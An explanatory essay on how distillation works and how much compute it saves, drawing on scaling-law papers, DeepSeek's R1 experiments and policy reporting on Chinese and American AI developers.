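# Can distillation cheaply reproduce a frontier AI model? The cost evidence

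## What distillation is and what counts as reproducing a frontier model

Distillation is training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The technique is about a decade old, but it became the subject of a public dispute in January 2025, when DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that seemed to match the best from far richer American laboratories. DeepSeek claimed that training cost just $6 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* recounts that unnamed sources explained the result by alleging that DeepSeek had distilled o1, a proprietary OpenAI model, without permission.

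The dispute has grown since, especially after American companies disclosed large query campaigns against their models in 2026. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report of November 2026, quotes a US official who said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Testing either position requires first defining "reproduce" and "cheaply", and both definitions depend on how developers build these models.

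### Where a teacher comes in

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* lists language use, broad reasoning and world knowledge as the capabilities this stage provides. The resulting model, called a base model, does not yet reliably follow instructions or work through a problem.

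Two more kinds of training follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the same prediction task, but with a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

A teacher can help at each of these stages. In pre-training it can clean, filter or rewrite raw text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes most distillation as benign work of roughly this sort, in which developers generate many tokens with a model to get a few good training tokens. In SFT the teacher writes the example answers, ideally with its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that precedes an answer. In RL it can set problems and grade the student's attempts.

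However, a teacher cannot make the student's attempts for it, because RL needs text that the student itself generated. Generating that text takes most of RL's compute, according to Interconnects. RL and related methods took about 5% of American firms' computing power in early 2024 and now take over half, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article says that a student can pick up some of a skill without trial and error, through SFT on answers from a teacher that learned the skill by RL. So a developer may get an RL-made skill for the cost of SFT if some teacher already has it, but must pay for RL if none does.

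### Matching probabilities and buying text

The method that gave distillation its name is narrower than what most people now mean by the word. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with networks that sort images and sounds into classes. Such a network computes a probability for every class, and the probabilities for the wrong classes also carry information. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a teacher network that assigns a picture a 30% chance of being a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. A student network trained on these four numbers can learn that dogs look much like cats and hardly at all like cars, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone.

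To get the probabilities, the network computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores by this formula:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities count for more in training. At T = 2, the ratio of dog to car in the example drops from 60 to about 8. The student trains at the same raised temperature to match the flattened distribution (the "soft targets"), then runs at T = 1 after training.

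Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation, so during training the student's only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the teacher gave that other digits were 3s. The student recognised 98.6% of the test 3s after they corrected one of its constants. They chose the value that did best on the test set, which somewhat inflates the result.

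The student was cheaper to run, but someone still had to train the large network in full. Companies routinely use distillation this way. Toner (2026) noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google's smaller Gemini Flash models come from its larger Gemini models. The present dispute is about savings in development cost for a company that did not pay to develop the teacher.

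For language models the strict method carries over directly. At each position in a text, the student trains to bring its whole distribution over next tokens close to the teacher's. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c))

The sum runs over all possible tokens c, and it is zero when the distributions agree. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes matching the teacher's distribution from the simpler practice of running ordinary SFT on text the teacher wrote. In SFT, the loss at each position is −log of the probability the student gave to the teacher's token, so the loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 10% and about 0.1 if it was 90%.

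Most people now call the simpler practice distillation, though Interconnects suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name. A developer sends questions to a stronger model through an API (application programming interface, the paid channel through which outside software reaches a model), keeps the answers and trains on them. Interconnects says that the strict method is not possible this way because APIs do not expose the right information, which is nearly true. *Create chat completion*, in OpenAI's API documentation, lets a customer request the probabilities of at most 20 candidate tokens at each position, a tiny part of the model's vocabulary, and warns that support varies for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers quote an error message rejecting all such requests for reasoning models, although one developer still got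 some probabilities from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to Claude that ignores such requests and never returns probabilities. That interface also omits the model's thinking, which Anthropic's native API can return in summarised form.

A buyer who gets only plain text loses less than the contrast suggests. Thinking Machines Lab notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on it has the same objective. The estimate is noisy. In Quanta Magazine's example, a student that sees only sampled labels would need about 200 draws, on average, to see "car" once. API restrictions therefore make the transfer less efficient, and hiding the reasoning trace removes some of the most useful text, but these measures do not prevent the transfer.

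*Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence, and adversarial when it relies on covert or indirect access, often in breach of the provider's terms. The training computation is the same in both cases.

### Off-policy and on-policy distillation

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes a solution and the student trains to predict that text token by token. For the sum 5 + 2 × 3, the teacher might write "2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11". The student practises only in situations that a good solver reaches. If it makes an early mistake when solving a problem itself, it has to continue from a position that its training texts never covered, and errors compound.

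In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text and the teacher model computes the probability of each token in it. Suppose the student answers a problem incorrectly with "5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21". If the student gave its opening step a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty on that step is log(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1. The final "21" gets almost no penalty because it follows from the earlier steps. RL, by contrast, would have signalled only that 21 was wrong. Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern when it used a large model to score a smaller one's wrong answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The penalties fell on the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, not on the final answer.

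Agarwal and colleagues note that the student must already generate text good enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. They started from students that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab likewise applies the method to models with a foundation from earlier training.

On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, but OpenAI's documentation describes probabilities only for the tokens in the model's own reply. The full method therefore suits teachers whose weights the developer has, either because it made the model or because someone else released the weights. It is common in that setting. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, all from Chinese developers, among the models trained with it. With a closed model, a developer can only approximate the method, by asking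 the teacher to grade or critique the student's attempts. The Frontier Model Forum describes both grading and critiquing as known adversarial techniques.

### Counting the compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with one rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only those.) The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and an appendix to *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open coding model, derives the factor of 6. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The rule leaves out the operations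 that relate each token to the ones before it. These grow with the length of the text, so the rule undercounts the computation needed to train on long reasoning traces.

For a student with 8 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens of teacher-written text, the rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹), or about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Thinking Machines Lab reports the same figure for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 prompts, which implies roughly 20,000 tokens per answer.

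Pre-training a hypothetical base model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Interconnects gives 20 billion tokens as the size of the SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an openly documented American model. Training the hypothetical model on that many tokens would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, 500 times less than pre-training. SFT takes far less compute than pre-training no matter who wrote the examples. At that stage, a teacher mostly reduces the cost of obtaining good examples, which the student's FLOP count does not include.

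The teacher also uses compute to generate the training data. Writing text needs only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a teacher with three times the student's parameters uses as much compute to write a dataset as the student uses to train on it once. Whoever runs the teacher can spread that compute over many students by reusing the dataset. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

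### What "reproduce" can mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a follower is a developer that tries to match it with much less compute than the leaders have. People use "match" in three senses, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest form of reproduction is matching a frontier model on chosen benchmarks. Thinking Machines Lab's 8-billion-parameter student reached 70% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, but nobody would call it a copy of a frontier model. A developer can concentrate its training examples on a chosen skill. Reuters similarly reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system.

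Matching broad capability means doing as well as the frontier model on tasks that the follower did not pick. The two senses can lead to different conclusions when the tests change. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* noted that Chinese models had slipped slightly further behind on benchmarks that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had added to its index, including one that tracks how often a model hallucinates. American companies had also released stronger models in the meantime, so the change of tests does not explain the whole gap. Toner's testimony fits this. She said that distillation works only as part of a larger training pipeline, where it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases, and that it cannot be used to take a model wholesale. That would require stealing the file that holds the model's parameters, which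 is a different offence.

In the most demanding sense, reproducing a frontier model means being able to build the next one unaided. Hindustan Times likens followers to a water-skier, who may at moments move faster than the boat but never passes it. According to Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had trained a model on o1's answers similarly warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Interconnects objects that students do sometimes pass their teachers. It recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. This example counters the claim that a student never passes its teacher, but it is little evidence that a follower can become independent, since Anthropic had built the teacher too.

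### What "cheaply" can be measured against

Suppose a follower spends $5 million on a model, covering the teacher's answers and the training. All the figures below are invented.

| The follower's $5 million set against | Invented cost | Looks cheaper by |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's whole research compute | $5 billion | 1,000 times |
| The leader's final training run | $50 million | 10 times |
| What the follower would have spent without a teacher | $10 million | 2 times |

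The factor of 1,000 comes from comparing the follower's final training run, which produced its released model, with the other company's total research compute, which also includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If the follower spent $500 million on its own experiments, comparing the two companies' total research spending gives a factor of 10.

Comparing one final run with another is fairer, but the difference in cost has several causes. A follower that starts a year later can use published methods, buy better chips for the same money and settle for a smaller model. In the invented case, those advantages account for a factor of 5 out of the 10, and the follower would have had them without a teacher. Only the remaining factor of 2 measures the saving from distillation. Anyone asking whether a ban on distillation would slow followers down needs that figure, while an investor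 wondering whether a leader can earn back its research spending has reason to look at the larger ratios. The saving from distillation is also the hardest figure to get, because it depends on what the follower would have spent to train its model without a teacher, which it never did.

The follower's reported costs can also be incomplete. Quanta Magazine reports that a Berkeley laboratory trained a reasoning model, Sky-T1, for less than $450. That sum covered fine-tuning an existing open model, but not its pre-training, which someone else had paid for.

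Estimates of how much compute distillation saves depend on what is counted, even within one experiment. Thinking Machines Lab started with a student that SFT on 400,000 prompts had brought to 60% on AIME 2024, and raised it to 70% by on-policy distillation. The lab estimated that getting the same gain from more SFT on teacher-written answers would take 9 times as much compute if the answers already existed, about 18 times as much if measured in GPU hours, and about 30 times as much if the teacher also had to write the answers. It never ran the longer SFT but extrapolated from the trend over the first 400,000 prompts. All three ratios leave out the initial SFT, which both methods share. With that and the teacher's writing included, the totals are about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the distillation route and 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for SFT alone, a ratio of a little over 4.

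## Theory: when learning from a teacher takes less compute than learning from data

Distillation saves training compute only if the student learns more from a token of the teacher's output than from a token of ordinary text, or learns something that is rare in ordinary text. Both are possible, and which one a developer can use depends on whether it sees the teacher's probabilities or only its text.

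### How much information a token carries

Ordinary training text gives a model one next token at each position. The information in that token, called its surprise, is −log₂ of the probability the model had assigned to it, measured in bits. A token with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit, and one with 10% carries 3.3. Much of this surprise is noise, such as whether the writer chose "big" or "large", which no model could have predicted.

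A teacher's probabilities remove most of the sampling noise in ordinary training text. Suppose the true probability of a token at some position is 5%. Estimating it from samples with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² = 1,900 samples from that position. Ordinary text gives the student only one, because it almost never repeats a long passage with a different continuation. The teacher gives its own estimate for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. This doesn't reduce training compute by a factor of 1,900, because a model also pools what it learns from similar positions, and because the teacher's estimates include its mistakes.

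The contrast with RL is larger. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, one pass-or-fail grade carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of one half, and 0.08 bits at one in a hundred. Now suppose a teacher writes a 1,000-token solution to the same problem, and the student would typically have given each token a probability of 70%. Each token then carries 0.51 bits and the solution about 515, more than 6,000 times as much as the grade on a hard problem.

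Many of those 515 bits, though, concern wording rather than what the developer wants, which the grade measures. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) reports that a teacher's and student's predictions can differ more on stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, so style dominates the training signal unless the developer caps each token's contribution. Worked solutions are also long. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They note that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, so a developer could use the same compute to train a larger student on ordinary answers. At equal compute, the traces were the better choice only on open-ended tasks and for students of at least 7 billion parameters.

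### The distillation scaling law

Counting bits gives a reason to expect distillation to save compute, but it doesn't show how much. The most thorough measurement is in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple and Oxford. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens of English web text. They used distillation in the strict sense, training students to match the teacher's full probability distribution at every position.

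The result is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training. The loss is the same −log measure as in SFT, averaged here over text the model hasn't trained on, so lower is better. For ordinary training without a teacher, the researchers fitted

L₀ = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E, at 1.22, is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The bracket is the extra loss from having a limited model and limited data, and the fitted constants are A = 3,355, B = 18,186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. For distillation they fitted this formula to 697 runs:

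Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/Nₛ^α′ + B′/Dₛ^β′)^γ′

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lₛ | The student's loss after distillation | |
| Lₜ | The teacher's loss | |
| L₀ | The loss the same student would reach on as many tokens without a teacher | |
| Nₛ | The student's parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary | |
| Dₛ | The number of tokens used for distillation | |
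| A′, α′ | How the student's size limits its imitation | 2,243; 0.321 |
| B′, β′ | How the number of tokens limits it | 24,181; 0.637 |
| γ′ | How the two limits combine | 0.764 |
| c₀, c₁ | How strongly the teacher's loss affects the difficulty of imitating it | 2.549; 522.6 |
| d₁ | The ratio of Lₜ to L₀ around which the effect of the teacher's loss changes | 1.315 |
| f₁ | How gradual that change is | 0.090 |

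The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. Larger students and longer training shrink the penalty. A better teacher has a lower loss, but its distribution is harder to copy, so the penalty is larger.

In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, Lₜ, so a small teacher that trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including when the researchers fitted it to weaker students and used it to predict the losses of stronger ones. Because the penalty is always positive, the formula predicts that a student can never beat its teacher, but some students that were larger than their teachers did. With enough further distillation, they fell back to the teacher's level.

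### The capacity gap

A better teacher is also harder to imitate, so improving the teacher can eventually make the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The table below applies the published constants to a student of 1 billion parameters distilled on 20 billion tokens. Trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher, this student would reach a loss of 2.37.

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
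|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 |
| 1.3 | 2.45 |

A teacher with a loss of 2.5 is worse than no teacher, and so is a nearly perfect one with a loss of 1.3. The last three rows are extrapolations, because even a teacher of 7.75 billion parameters, one of the largest in the study, has a loss of about 2.0. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw the gap directly in some of their runs.

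The proof covers a simplified case in which the teacher and the student each build an approximation by adding up simple functions from a list. The teacher has a longer list, and both have a limit on the total weight they can give to their functions. As the teacher's list grows, its error falls, but it spreads its weight over functions that the student lacks and puts less on the ones the student can copy.

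An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the best teacher size depends only on the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case that holds when every teacher has had the most efficient amount of training for its size. The gap still appears in practice. In *KDFP* (2026), replacing a teacher of 2.8 billion parameters with one of 6.9 billion mostly failed to help the students. The paper suggests a more specific reason than size, that the larger teacher's internal representations were twice as wide as the student's.

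The capacity gap is mostly a problem for followers who choose the cheapest plan, distilling a frontier model into a very small student. They can use a weaker teacher instead, or distil the frontier model into a mid-sized model first and then distil that into the small one. A student about as large as the teacher should have much less trouble, but then the follower has to train and run a large model.

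### Who pays for the teacher

The law gives a loss for each student, and comparing routes also requires their compute. Extending the 6ND rule to distillation gives

C ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

where Nₜ is the teacher's size and Dₜ the number of tokens it trained on. The first term is the student's training and the second is the teacher's forward pass over the student's tokens, which disappears if someone has already stored the results. The third is the teacher's own training, which disappears if the teacher already exists. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count that includes the cost of long contexts.)

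With a teacher whose loss is 2.0, the same student of 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.28 after 20 billion tokens. According to the formula for ordinary training, it would need about 58 billion tokens to reach that loss without a teacher. The table gives the compute for each method in units of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Route to a loss of 2.28 | Student's training | Teacher's forward pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
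| Ordinary text | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Distillation, teacher's probabilities already stored | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Distillation, teacher of 3 billion parameters | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Distillation, teacher of 7.75 billion parameters | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Distillation reduces compute by a factor of 2.9 at best. The factor falls to about 1.5 with the small teacher, and with the larger teacher distillation takes more compute than ordinary training. Both teachers have the same loss, which the smaller one would reach by training on roughly 1 trillion tokens and the larger one on 155 billion. This is why Busbridge and colleagues recommend small, heavily trained teachers to anyone whose compute budget has to cover the teacher's forward pass.

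None of these totals includes training the teacher, which would take about 72 units for the larger teacher and more for the smaller one. Either figure is at least 20 times the compute needed to train the student on ordinary text. The paper's general finding is that training a teacher just to distill one student never gives a better student than spending the same total compute on training the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, or when its owner will also use it for other students or serve it to customers.

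A second condition is that the student doesn't train for too long. The student's size limits how low its loss can go, whether it learns from a teacher or from data. With unlimited text, ordinary training reaches that limit, while distillation reaches it only with an ideally chosen teacher. Ordinary training therefore does better beyond a certain number of training tokens, and this threshold rises with the student's size. For the example above, the formula puts it somewhere in the trillions of tokens, well beyond the range of the experiments. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that it may be most efficient to start with distillation and switch to ordinary training later.

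The paper also estimates that distillation takes about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training to bring a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4, and about half to bring a 10-billion-parameter student to 2.2. It gives both figures for the case where the developer also trains the teacher. This is probably a slip, since according to the paper's preceding paragraph, distillation always takes more compute than ordinary training in that case.

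The larger of the two savings, roughly half the training compute, is for a badly undertrained model. By the formula for ordinary training, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 19 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is only about 2 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule of thumb for efficient training is 20, and developers now train small models on far more than that. The saving shrinks as the target loss gets closer to the best the model can reach.

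### Skills from RL and skills from pre-training

The work above concerns pre-training. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also considers RL. His rough estimate is that distilling skills learned by RL is "much, much cheaper" than the RL itself, particularly when the student is the base model from which the RL started. He thinks distilling a pre-trained model also takes less compute than repeating the pre-training, but is unsure how much less. For example, he doesn't know whether a developer could distil GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, into an equally good base model with a fifth of the original training compute. He isn't very confident that distilling from scratch would save a lot of compute, though he would expect it to if the developer wanted only some of the capabilities.

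Greenblatt offers this as a judgement and reports no experiment to support it, but the ordering fits the calculations above. A teacher's solution replaces many failed attempts, each of which provides a small fraction of a bit of information. In pre-training, a teacher's output replaces ordinary text, which is already fairly informative.

However, Greenblatt's RL case is easier than a follower's, because he has in mind a developer that owns the teacher, can generate any examples it likes and still has the original base model. A follower starts from a different base model, possibly a weaker one, and may see only a summary of the reasoning. Greenblatt expects distillation from legible inputs and outputs to become much less efficient if models do more of their thinking in a form people can't read, because the student would have to reconstruct more hidden computation. A follower faces a similar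 problem when a provider withholds readable reasoning.

Claims of far larger savings usually depend on leaving something out. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, put the compute saving at more than 2,000 for a student that DeepSeek made by distilling a version of R1 into Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their calculation runs as follows:

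- Pre-training Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Writing an estimated 600 million tokens with the teacher and training the student on them took about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost all of it in the teacher.

But the student began as a pre-trained Qwen3 model, so it also needed the first amount. When that amount is counted on both sides, distillation added about 0.05% to the compute and saved none. The calculation doesn't include Greenblatt's comparison, which is with the compute RL would have needed for the same improvement.

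### From small models to text bought from a frontier model

Applying the scaling law to the present dispute requires several large extrapolations, the first of which is in scale. Training the largest model in Busbridge and colleagues' range on their largest token count would take about 3.9 × 10²² FLOP. Wani and colleagues use an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, or about 1,000 times as much.

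The law also predicts loss on web text, which is a poor guide to the skills at issue. Most of the models in the study scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

The teacher's full probability distribution takes up about 129 kilobytes per token, or 2.6 petabytes for the 20 billion tokens in the example, so Busbridge and colleagues tested keeping only part of it. Keeping the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, more than the 0.09 gained from having a teacher in the worked example. Giving ordinary next-token prediction a 30% weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the full method. OpenAI's API returns at most 20 candidates per position, so its customers can't easily copy this fix.

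A buyer who receives plain text gets only a noisy sample of the teacher's distribution, including the teacher's errors. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for sampled text, but they didn't test this and say they can't be sure. There is reason to doubt it for general pre-training, because the saving they measured came from seeing whole distributions. The buyer can still choose the subject, and can ask for thousands of worked solutions of a kind that people rarely write down. For that kind of data, the relevant alternative to distillation is RL.

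The method for generating the teacher's text also affects what the student learns. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces training on a teacher's text to Kim and Rush in 2016, who searched for the teacher's most probable output. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's most probable token at each position, the students became overconfident, and more training made this worse. Sampling avoids that bias but produces more varied text, which is harder to learn. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) compared low-temperature and high-temperature samples of 50,000 mathematics answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as training data for a student with 4 billion parameters. The student's capacity limited how much it could learn from the more varied high-temperature answers, and adding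 more of them didn't bring proportional gains.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closest to giving a scaling law for later stages of training. It finds that the student's lowest error is nearly proportional to the teacher's remaining error and falls as a power of the student's size. When two teachers score equally, the smaller one transfers its skill better. The formula, fitted without the largest student and teacher, predicted results for them to within 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. But the paper studies on-policy distillation between models of one family, which someone buying text from an API can only approximate.

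For reasoning traces, which are what a follower would buy, the evidence consists of curves of student performance against the number of examples. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) describes only a "potential" law for models trained on traces, then tries to beat it with a small number of carefully chosen examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found instead that accuracy kept rising with more traces, even when they were picked at random. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the gains continued but had nearly levelled off by 88,900 examples. These curves depend on the student and the tasks, and they can't be turned into a compute saving without knowing how much compute the student would have needed to reach the same level by other means. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes scaling relationships of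 the Busbridge type as results about pre-training on reference text, so a follower buying answers from a frontier model has no fitted law to apply.

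## Controlled experiments: how much data and compute a distilled student needs

There is no fitted law for bought text, so the best evidence on what it takes to distil a model comes from experiments in which developers trained students on a known amount of a teacher's output. The most influential are in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1. The company trained six smaller models on R1's outputs and compared one of them with a model trained by RL from the same base.

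### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek assembled 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, and the rest covered ordinary tasks such as writing and translation. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) rounds to 4 billion. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several solutions from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, so the teacher generated more text than the students were trained on. Making the dataset took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

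DeepSeek then fine-tuned open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, going through the examples two or three times. The R1 paper describes only SFT on the examples, which means the students learned from text, although Epoch AI describes this as distillation in the strict sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities. An outsider who could get the same text could have done the same fine-tuning.

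The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
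| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about 10 points of R1 on every test. It needs almost as much compute per token as R1, though, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Smaller students trailed R1 by much more, except on MATH-500, where even the smallest scored 84%.

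The smallest student also looks strong or weak depending on the test. It beat GPT-4o on AIME 2024 by 28.9% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek highlights that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could outscore the best closed non-reasoning models in mathematics. But GPT-4o was about 16 points ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of capabilities.

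### The same base model, with and without a teacher

The students might have learned to reason without a teacher, so these scores don't show what the teacher contributed. To test this, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for its 32-billion-parameter student, with RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
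|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The paper doesn't give the compute for either run, but its settings allow a rough estimate. Each RL step used 512 attempts, so the whole RL run used more than 5 million attempts. Assuming they averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Two or three passes over the teacher's examples would take 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. On this estimate, distillation gave much better scores with about a third of the compute. The gap in GPU time was probably wider, because GPUs generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

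DeepSeek concludes that small models trained by large-scale RL may not even match distilled ones. That was true of its own RL recipe in January 2025, but two months later Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which relied heavily on RL and is the same size as DeepSeek's distilled student. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives QwQ-32B 79.5% on AIME 2024 and 65.6% on GPQA Diamond, both above the distilled student. QwQ-32B didn't start its RL from a plain base model, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a 32-billion-parameter model could clearly score higher than DeepSeek's did after its RL run.

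R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek built on the way to R1, shows how far RL can go with a larger base. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped SFT, so the model saw no worked examples in this stage. For each question it made 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers and the format. The training method then compared each attempt's reward r with those of the others in its group:

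Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

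Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the final R1's 79.8%. So a developer with a strong base model can obtain frontier-level mathematical reasoning without buying a teacher model's solutions. But the developer must still pay for the reinforcement learning, which took 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 20 times as many as writing the 800,000 examples. R1-Zero was also narrower than R1, scoring 46.6% against R1's 83.3% on a test of following format instructions.

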